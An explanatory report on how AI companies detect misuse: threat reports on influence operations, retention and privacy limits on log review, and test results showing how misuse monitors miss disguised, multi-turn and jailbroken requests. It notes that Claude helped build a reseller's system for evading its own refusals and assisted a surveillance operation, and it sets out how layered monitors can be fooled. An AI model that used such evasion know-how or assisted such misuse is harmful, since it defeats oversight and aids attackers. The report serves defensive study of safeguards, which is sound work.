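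OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Logs record what users write, and users may exaggerate to impress a superior or a client. OpenAI's check against outside news coverage is therefore stronger evidence than the operators' own account.

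At the same time, OpenAI banned an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven invented bylines. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. A filter would receive much the same input from a real editor asking ChatGPT to tighten an article on foreign policy. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or who was ultimately behind either operation, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the operators return.

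### Leads from outside the logs

A company's own logs usually contain only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers rarely use only one platform and may use different AI models for different parts of their work.

Google has more sources than most AI companies because it also runs a large security business. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Gemini with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google subsidiary that investigates break-ins for clients. In one case, hackers tracked as UNC2814 misused Gemini under a false professional pretext, the kind of claim a filter can't check.

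In the same round of reporting, Google said it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that defenders do not yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. An investigator who starts with an attack and traces the tools behind it can find misuse that an AI company's log review missed.

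Outside tips provided the first lead in two of the nine influence operations described in Anthropic's September report. One tip came from OpenAI and concerned a campaign in Kenya. The other came from researchers who track the Russian mercenary group Wagner, and it led Anthropic to an account that produced daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Claude had refused that user's most dangerous request, to name real people as militants, but had helped with scripts, contracts and forged government documents.

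The two-in-nine figure can't be used to estimate the share of operations Anthropic misses, because the company chose which cases to publish, and operations that both it and outsiders overlooked may have gone unreported. Companies could measure this better by recording every credible tip and publishing how many of the reported operations they had already found. If a company had found 6 of 10 before the tips arrived, that would suggest it detects roughly 60 percent of operations of the kind that outsiders notice.

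### How reliable are threat reports?

Threat reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse get past filters, but they don't reliably show how often this happens. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical ones. It was also free to choose which successes and failures to include.

Some readers doubt the reports themselves, as well as the selection of cases. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic publishes "stuff that cannot be verified" and that the media repeat it without asking questions. Combs also mentions a broader accusation that AI companies stir up panic to show how powerful their models are. The complaint about the media has some merit, since a news story that summarises a threat report doesn't independently confirm it.

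Anthropic also has a stake in these findings. The companies it accuses of copying Claude are its competitors, and in its February announcement it used the accusations to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips. Its biology cases help justify the vetting programmes it already runs. This stake is a reason to want outside confirmation, though it doesn't make the findings false.

Outsiders can check some of these cases more fully than others. For several influence operations, Anthropic published website addresses and archived posts that other researchers can examine. Its account of a commercial surveillance company matches a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, and Microsoft had separately described one of the Russian espionage methods in July 2026. Outsiders can't check the biology cases in this way, because Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers,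 institutions and countries to protect the scientists from harm.

The September report also includes details that a company concerned only with its image would probably have left out. Anthropic admits that Claude helped build the reseller's system for avoiding Claude's refusals, and that Claude complied with one Chinese surveillance operation across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. These admissions make the individual accounts more believable, though they can't show what else Anthropic omitted.

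Anthropic says it published its findings because it believes it has a responsibility to disclose misuse of its services, and because it hopes other developers will recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. It also wants governments and the public to see evidence that only AI companies have. To its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons.

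Intent is the hardest thing to establish from a log. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the descriptions of two research targets vague in progress reports. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic considered this inconsistent with good-faith work on medicines, but Anthropic's own report does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm. A scientist may have innocent reasons for being vague, such as protecting unpublished results. Anthropic also points out that even a sincere scientist might not know the purpose of the work, and gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

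## What do privacy and data-retention rules keep reviewers from seeing?

Reviewers can search only the conversations that the AI company has kept and lets them read. Companies keep flagged conversations longest, so records of misuse that no monitor noticed tend to be deleted first. Some business customers don't let the AI company keep anything.

### How long companies keep conversations

The retention periods below come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, and OpenAI's terms for its API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

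| Traffic | What the company keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer chats that the user deletes | Back-end copy | Up to 30 days |
| Claude consumer chats, if the user allows training | Copy without identifying details | Up to 5 years |
| Claude consumer chats flagged as violations | Text | Up to 2 years |
| The same flagged chats | Classifier scores | Up to 7 years |
| Business use of Claude Fable and Mythos | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days by default |
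| OpenAI API, standard terms | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No prompts or answers, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse | Not applicable |

In November 2025, Anthropic had the same two-year and seven-year limits for flagged chats in its business products. Both companies can keep data longer if the law requires it or if they need the data to stop abuse.

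Whether any evidence survives can therefore depend on whether a classifier flagged it. Suppose two people use Claude for fraud and delete their chats every week. If a classifier flags only the first person's chats, Anthropic can keep that text for two years, while its copies of the second person's chats normally disappear within 30 days of deletion. A search three months later would find only the chats the classifier had already flagged.

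Anthropic can also keep the scores for five years longer than the text. In the fourth year, it might still have a record that a conversation scored high, but nobody could reread the conversation to check whether the score was right.

Anthropic could search all 133 million contractor exchanges that had bypassed its biological-weapons classifiers over eleven months because it had kept them. If it had deleted exchanges after 30 days, only about 12 million would have been left, assuming steady traffic.

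### Who can read them

Anthropic's "covered models" are those it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, currently the Fable and Mythos models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required business customers to let it store their conversations with these models. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read those conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each time they open one.

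Recording each time a reviewer opens a conversation has almost no effect on detection, because the reviewer still sees the whole conversation. Locking conversations by default probably hinders detection more, because it makes it harder for a company to read conversations that its automated systems did not flag, and it has to read some of these to estimate how much misuse those systems miss.

### Zero data retention

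Under a zero-data-retention contract, the AI company processes a request, returns the answer and keeps neither. OpenAI offers these contracts to approved API customers and extended them to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why banks, healthcare companies and law firms want such terms. Many must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have clearance. If another company stores the data, these businesses may also have to notify all their customers and update contracts.

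Some executives also worry about trade secrets, fearing that AI companies will use what they learn to build competing products (Forlini, 2026, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). OpenAI and Anthropic both say they don't train on business customers' data without permission.

Real-time checks still run under these contracts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that its classifiers and enforcement systems apply to all traffic, and OpenAI's automated checks still evaluate each exchange separately. But without stored text, several kinds of later search become impossible:

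- Reviewers cannot read an account's history. They might know that a click farm sent 400 requests, but not that all 400 asked for reviews of the same phone case.
- Investigators who find a stolen access key for sale cannot look up what the thief did with it.
- Engineers cannot run an improved classifier on old exchanges to find the misuse that the previous version missed.
- Analysts cannot group these customers' conversations with similar ones from other accounts.

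OpenAI can withdraw the arrangement for particular models and a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then store and read the exchanges that its classifiers flag. However, it has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, which could warn a dishonest one, and it can't recover exchanges it never stored.

### Anthropic's change of course in 2026

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It required 30 days of storage because some attacks show up only across many requests. These include espionage campaigns and attempts to find a working jailbreak by sending hundreds of variations of a prompt.

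Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic had acknowledged its data-retention rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic did not apply the rule to its latest Opus model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, but many customers still objected.

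In August, OpenAI instead promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns across exchanges without letting its staff read them. Two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business.

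OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that checking exchanges one at a time was not enough, yet both were willing to check some customers' exchanges only that way. This makes more sense for a well-known bank than for an anonymous account, but a bank's employee can still misuse a model, and a thief can steal the bank's access key. Anthropic says some of the misuse it had seen in recent months involved credentials stolen from business customers.

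### Searching data that the customer holds

Anthropic released a test version of its system on November 23. Customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic software that occasionally does 15-minute scans for signs of sophisticated attacks.

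If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the customer's security team. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that these alerts contain no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own storage. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the data. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

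This recovers much of what zero data retention gives up. A scan can connect requests from different sessions, such as those in an operation that Pogorelec describes, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. It still has several weaknesses compared with a log that the AI company can read:

- The customer has to investigate. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out, a regulated firm now has to staff the alert queue itself. If the customer is a front for the attacker, the alert tells the attacker that the software has noticed something.
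- Anthropic cannot use the data to train classifiers. An attack found in one bank's records will not become a training example that protects the next bank, unless the first one chooses to share it.
- Each customer's data is in a separate store. Neither company's announcement explains how its software would connect pieces of an attack that came from two different customers.
- The records cover a limited period. If a customer keeps only the required 30 days, a scan of a steady six-month project can never see more than about a sixth of it at once.

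OpenAI is also testing stronger privacy protections that would keep it from seeing prompts and answers even while its model processes them. Real-time classifiers would presumably have to run inside the same sealed system as the model.

### Privacy safeguards in log tools

Even when a company has the text, its tools may hide parts of it from reviewers. In its general research mode, Anthropic's Clio leaves private details out of its summary of each conversation and its description of each group of conversations. It also has a minimum group size and a final check for private information.

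Tamkin and colleagues define private information to include details that identify a 15-person business or a village of 100 people. They found none in the groups that Clio produced from 5,000 conversations. This test provides evidence of privacy but not a mathematical guarantee, because the established methods for proving anonymity are hard to apply to written descriptions.

Each layer can hide misuse as well as private details. If 40 accounts ask for insulting messages about the same schoolteacher, summaries that omit the name describe 40 requests for insults, and an analyst can't tell that they share a target. The minimum group size can hide an operation run from a few accounts. The final check could remove a group that publishes people's home addresses if its description named any of those people, even though reviewers should see such privacy violations.

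Searches for misuse skip the minimum size and the final check, and only authorised staff can see the results. Tamkin and colleagues also said in 2024 that Anthropic did not ban anyone automatically based on Clio's results. This protects honest users from mistaken summaries but slows enforcement. The published studies also left out business customers, which is a harder limit to get around. They therefore contain no evidence about misuse by businesses or by people who have stolen a business's key.

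### Models that run on other people's computers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately. The developer has no logs of that use and no accounts to ban, and its classifiers run only if the user installs them. A cloud company that rents out access to the model may keep logs, but they belong to that company and cover only its own customers.

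The developer can still learn about misuse from victims, security companies or files that an attacker leaves behind. This evidence usually arrives after the harm, and it may not show which model the attacker used.

Strict retention rules can push customers towards these models. Forlini reports that companies are considering them partly to keep control of their data, though the models need more technical skill to run and may be less capable. When an honest company switches, the job of monitoring mostly moves to its own security team, but a malicious user has no reason to monitor their own use. Mali's phone surveillance system used a local model, so it could keep running after Anthropic banned its developer.

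### False accusations, appeals and the police

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material. The company therefore keeps flagged images for people to review, even those from customers with zero data retention. It may also report ChatGPT users to the police if they repeatedly break the rules on such material.

Reviewers can make serious mistakes when the content they see doesn't show why it was created, as happened in a case involving photo storage rather than a chatbot. In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that a father in San Francisco had photographed an infection in his toddler's groin because a nurse asked for pictures. His phone copied the photos to Google, whose systems flagged them as child abuse. Google's reviewers looked at the photos but couldn't tell from them that a nurse had asked for them. Google closed his account, including his email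 and phone service, and the police investigated him. The police concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told the newspaper that there could be thousands more such cases. Automatic reports would make them more likely. In the earlier hypothetical service, 186 flags a day remained after a second check, and about 100 of them were false, so sending them all to the police would implicate innocent people about 100 times a day. But a company that waits for certainty may fail to report a real threat, and the law limits how long it can wait to report child abuse material.

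Privacy advocates can also point out that stored conversations can be stolen, obtained by court order or used in ways the customer never agreed to. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could be used for inappropriate monitoring and that some users may find it invasive. Safety teams reply that deleting all conversations protects attackers as well as ordinary users, and that customers whose API keys have been stolen need someone to notice the misuse.

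Deletion can also hurt the person accused, because the conversation may be the best proof of innocence. Under OpenAI's new system, a business customer that wants to appeal can send the relevant exchanges to OpenAI, whose staff otherwise can't read them. That works if the customer still has the records and is free to share them. A law firm might have to choose between losing access to a model and revealing a client's secrets. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and verifiable software can provide stronger guarantees than a written promise not to look, but lists appeals among the remaining challenges.

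## How well do these monitors work against attacks they were not tested on?

A monitor's test results can be a poor predictor of how well it will detect a new kind of attack. In Google DeepMind's tests, the same probe missed 2 percent of one set of unfamiliar attacks and 42 percent of another. An attacker who can keep trying will look for the kinds of attack that the monitor misses more often.

Developers judge their monitors by replaying recorded attacks, paying people to find new ones and watching live traffic, but each method misses something different.

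### Recorded attacks, paid attackers and live traffic

Replaying recorded attacks takes the fewest resources of any method. The company runs attacks from an earlier exercise through a new monitor and counts how many it misses. This allows a fair comparison because every monitor is tested on the same attacks, which is why Anthropic used about 7,000 recorded exchanges to compare its all-layer probe with its separate classifiers.

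The attacker in a recorded attack can't respond to being blocked, so a low miss rate shows only that the monitor would have stopped most of the recorded attacks. A high miss rate is more informative, because a monitor that fails against attacks that weren't designed to evade it will probably do worse against attacks that were.

Paid red-teamers change their approach after each failure, as a real attacker would. What they find depends on how skilled they are, how long they work and what the company rewards, and their failure to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists.

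No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that got a model protected by the company's two-stage cascade to answer all eight forbidden questions in detail similar to an unprotected model's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues add in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. They don't say how many jailbreaks there were or how long the work took.

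They report no such finding for the later production system, which adds a probe. Testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in that system in about 1,700 hours, but the same kind of exercise had failed to find the earlier system's universal jailbreaks. The result therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what experts could do.

Live traffic is the only one of these sources that involves ordinary users, so it best measures how often a monitor interrupts them. However, it reveals almost nothing about what the monitor misses. If a monitor flags 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, the rest could include five harmful exchanges or five thousand. A fall in flags is also ambiguous, because attackers may have given up or learned to avoid detection. Log review can find some of the missed cases, but only those that reviewers recognise.

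Anthropic's live trial of its production system was also limited because the system blocked nothing, so attackers had no reason to adapt to it.

### Unfamiliar attacks on Google's monitors

Kramár and colleagues used recorded and synthetic attacks to test how well monitors for cyber misuse worked on material unlike their training data. They made two harder sets from short, plainly worded harmful requests, one by applying publicly known jailbreaks and the other by having a language model rewrite the requests to disguise their purpose. An automated grader checked that answers to the rewritten requests would still be harmful. A separate set contained conversations that became malicious over several turns.

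The table shows the share of attacks that each monitor missed.

| Monitor | Plain requests | Known jailbreaks | Disguised requests | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 10.6% | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Windowed attention probe (selected) | 8.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 26.3% |
| Final AlphaEvolve probe | 9.7% | 11.3% | 27.6% | 32.1% |
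| Early AlphaEvolve probe | 9.3% | 42.3% | 28.1% | 33.2% |
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe switched to highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The last two probes each flagged at least 70 percent of the harmless security conversations, and the final one also flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts. These false alarms make their results less impressive than they first appear. The monitors with tolerable false positive rates each missed between about 20 and 50 percent of disguised requests.

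A developer who had tested only plain requests would not have anticipated most of these differences. The two AlphaEvolve probes missed nearly the same share of plain requests, but the early one missed almost four times as many known jailbreaks.

The selected probe caught more of the harmful requests after the team added jailbreaks to them. It missed 8.6 percent of the plain versions but only 2.4 percent of the jailbroken ones, even though its training data contained no jailbreak set. The most likely explanation is that well-known jailbreaks contain text that looks suspicious on its own. That helps the probe catch people who copy old jailbreaks, but a new jailbreak may not contain such text.

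Probes can also miss types of attack they were trained on. The selected probe missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test, even though its training data included synthetic multi-turn attacks.

In the final version, the language model disguised each request in a single attempt, so the team's term "adaptive" is too strong. An earlier version revised its attacks after learning whether they had worked, but the team dropped it because it did not do significantly better. A skilled person who learns from each block might well do better than either version. Kramár and colleagues suspect that some of the misses are labelling errors, which would make the monitors look worse than they are.

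Automated attack-finding can make a monitor look weaker than it is. In early runs, AlphaEvolve learned to produce inputs that crashed the server, because the scoring counted a missing response as a successful attack. These crashes inflated the success rate until the team changed the scoring.

A probe's performance on one dataset was also only a limited guide to its performance on another. The team trained each design from 100 different random starting points and kept the version that did best on a validation set. Another version of the same design often did much better on the test set, but the team had no way to identify it beforehand.

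Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. Such attackers have beaten most of the published defences that researchers have tested against them.

### Data from sources the probe has never seen

Part of the problem is that developers usually divide one dataset into training and test examples. Both sets then share the same authors, style and choice of topics, so a probe can score well by learning those patterns. A stricter test uses a whole dataset that was left out of training.

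The difference can be large. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, cite earlier work by Fomin in which the AUC of classifiers for malicious prompts was 8 to 16 points lower (on a 100-point scale) under the stricter test. They also cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which probes scored above 98 percent on familiar data but had learned trigger words and patterns of phrasing.

David and Fomin tried to narrow this gap without new training data. They added a short instruction after the user's message, took the model's activations at the end of it, and then removed the instruction so it could not affect the answer. They tested the method on three open models and 13 public datasets, nine of which contained malicious prompts, leaving out one dataset at a time. The table shows the average change in AUC, in points, compared with a probe without the instruction.

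| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request to label it A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| A request to label it malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The malicious-or-benign instruction improved probe performance in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. It helped most where the original probe was weak. On two datasets, Llama's AUC rose from about 80 to 90. Qwen's probe had less room to improve because it already scored close to the maximum.

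Surprisingly, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the meaningful ones. Asking the model to sort the message into a class seems to make harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, whatever the classes are called. Naming the real classes helped mainly at strict thresholds, which a company would use for such a probe, though David and Fomin describe that result as noisy. They do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

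The averages also hid a serious failure on one dataset, where the request to read carefully cut the AUC from 83 to 63, even though it helped on some others. A company that chose its probe by average score could end up with one that is nearly useless against a particular kind of attack.

An improvement of up to four points is worth having for so little computation, but it probably closes only part of the gap. The datasets were recorded in advance, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would hold against an attacker actively trying to evade the monitor.

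### Harm or surface features?

If a monitor recognises harmful requests by their usual phrasing, an attacker can defeat it by phrasing one differently. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested a related question, whether a detector meant to enforce a written rule uses the rule at all.

They used regulatory cases, each of which pairs a rule with a scenario. One rule might require a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the scenario might describe a company that kept it for 400. A simple probe on a small Llama model separated violations from acceptable cases well, with an average AUC of 0.952 across 20 fields of regulation. The researchers then tampered with the cases and retrained the probe:

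- Without the rule, the AUC was 0.955.
- With a rule from an unrelated field, it was again 0.955.
- With the rule but no scenario, it fell to 0.563, close to guessing.

The probe had evidently learned that some scenarios sound like violations. Even a direction that separates positive from negative film reviews scored 0.914 on the same cases, presumably because people describe violations in negative terms.

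The original cases allowed this shortcut, so the researchers built a benchmark that rules it out. Each of its 200 groups combines two opposite rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require deleting data within 90 days, and the other might forbid deleting it before 90 days have passed. Deleting the data after 30 days obeys the first rule and breaks the second, while deleting it after 400 days does the reverse. A detector that ignores the rule gives each scenario the same verdict under both rules, so it can never get all four combinations right. Random guessing would get all four right 6.25 percent of the time.

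| Detector | AUC | Groups with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Program that counts words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Simple probes, not retrained | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe retrained on this benchmark | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| General language model, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Same language model, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

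The failure of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard is unsurprising because these safety classifiers have fixed categories and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard's failure is more troubling because its developers designed it to apply whatever policy the user supplies. In a separate test, it correctly located the relevant clause more than 90 percent of the time. But when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the behaviour, it changed its verdict in only 7.1 percent of cases.

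Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference, although the test covered only 40 groups and the estimated range for the true figure is about 59 to 85 percent. This matters for companies that give a general model a written policy instead of training a classifier. They can edit the policy in a minute, but the model's verdicts may not change if it has to answer without reasoning first. Before relying on an edited policy, they should test the model on pairs of cases that differ only in the rule.

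Sadhu and colleagues also tested their probe on unfamiliar sources. They pooled 11 collections of regulatory and safety data and left each one out of training in turn. The probe's average AUC was 0.728 on the collection left out, compared with 0.849 when the training data came from the same collection. A program that counts words also averaged 0.728. Thresholds transferred even less well. When a single threshold for every field was set to catch 95 percent of violations, the probe also flagged 77 to 94 percent of acceptable cases.

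This audit is limited evidence about misuse monitors. It concerns compliance with regulations, and its main experiments used a small, billion-parameter model and a probe much simpler than Anthropic's or Google's. A classifier that Anthropic trains to enforce one fixed policy doesn't need the policy's text with every exchange, so it can ignore that text and still enforce the policy.

Probes do not depend entirely on vocabulary either. When the researchers left the main regulatory collection out of training, their probe scored 0.783 on it and the word-counting program scored 0.523. Tsatsos's probes also beat a text-based classifier on prompts that shared alarming words. Together, the results suggest that fast monitors detect broad signs of wrongdoing that usually accompany harm. They are much less reliable on harmful requests that lack these signs, such as disguised attacks, and on harmless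 requests that show them, such as innocent questions about poisons.

### Independent tests of whole systems

Outside testers usually attack the complete service, including the model's own refusals, so their results show how well all the layers of defense work together but not how much each monitor contributes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests safeguards in partnership with leading AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, though the work required varied greatly. For one model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that gave access to help with biological misuse. For another, released six months later, the same kind of result took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak.

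Protection was also uneven within a single system. Jailbreaks were often much easier to find outside biology, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak at all. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, gives an example in which it took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness.

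Results from 2026 continue this pattern. In February, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

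FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, ran a less demanding test in July. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity.

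| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | Above $14,200 |

These results are compatible with the institute's because FAR.AI tested known techniques, which a company can prepare for, while the institute's experts also invent new ones. FAR.AI calls the test a floor and warns that passing it does not make a model secure. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the success rate of such attacks is probably below 0.3 percent, but that estimate doesn't cover attacks an expert chooses deliberately.

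The large gap between companies also weakens the protection the stronger ones provide, because someone Claude refuses can take the same request to a model that costs $58 to break.

### What an attack costs the attacker

Defenders reply that a monitor can be useful even if it can be beaten, because getting past it takes skill and time, and there is good evidence that it does. Bounty participants took 33 hours on average to find each high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's two-stage cascade, and the UK institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts did.

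However, the attacker spends most of this time and money only once. If a universal jailbreak takes seven hours to find and then works on 100 questions, that is about four minutes per question. The attacker can also share or sell the jailbreak, and automated tools reduce the skill required. For a well-funded group, seven hours or $14,200 is a small obstacle. The time and expense are most likely to deter people who act alone, have little expertise and don't know anyone who can supply a working jailbreak.

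Attacks can also make the model's answers worse, as they did when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on hard science questions. An attacker who gets wrong answers to half their technical questions, and can't tell which half, gains much less than a successful jailbreak might suggest.

The UK institute's results are evidence against relying on jailbreaks to make a model's answers worse. When the institute used its universal jailbreaks to extract forbidden information, the answers were almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. How much quality is lost therefore depends on the attack, and the best attackers can apparently avoid most of the loss. A company should measure the accuracy of the answers each time it finds a new jailbreak, because one that preserves the model's abilities is far more urgent to fix.

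### Whether layers fail together

A second monitor helps if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Google's selected probe missed about 42 percent of disguised requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues don't report how many requests got past both. It would be about 9 percent if the two monitors' mistakes were independent, and about 21 percent if the probe missed every request that Flash missed.

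Anthropic has more direct evidence, since its mixture of probe and classifier let through far fewer recorded attacks than either did alone. But a real attacker searches for an attack that gets through, and once they find one, it doesn't matter how rarely both layers miss the same attack on average. Anthropic's two-stage cascade also blocked an exchange only if both classifiers flagged it, so an attacker could succeed by fooling either one.

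Layers of monitoring that use different kinds of information should be harder to defeat at once. Finding a jailbreak may take thousands of attempts, and a monitor that compares exchanges across accounts can detect the search even if the final attack looks harmless. Tests that let people attack freely for weeks leave out this protection, whereas a real attacker could lose the account long before succeeding. This is a good reason to combine real-time monitors with log review, though the combination helps less against attackers who can replace banned accounts quickly, as the resale networks did, or who develop the jailbreak on another company's model first.

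### Training on newly discovered attacks

Companies can also fix weaknesses after someone finds them. The UK institute shares its findings with developers, and its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. It partly credits improvements in some safeguards to faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI similarly argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the models that failed its test were vulnerable to attacks that other developers already defend against.

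Retraining can work very well when the new examples resemble later attacks, as when Google trained its attention probe on long prompts. But the multi-turn results show that adding a category to the training data does not guarantee that the monitor will learn to recognise it.

The speed of the company's response also matters, because a jailbreak keeps working until the company learns of it, retrains the monitor and checks for new false alarms. Anthropic has admitted that some of its fixes took longer than it had hoped. A late fix may still interrupt someone who needs months of help, but it may be too late to stop someone who needs a single answer. If the jailbreak works on a model whose weights are public, the developer can't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.
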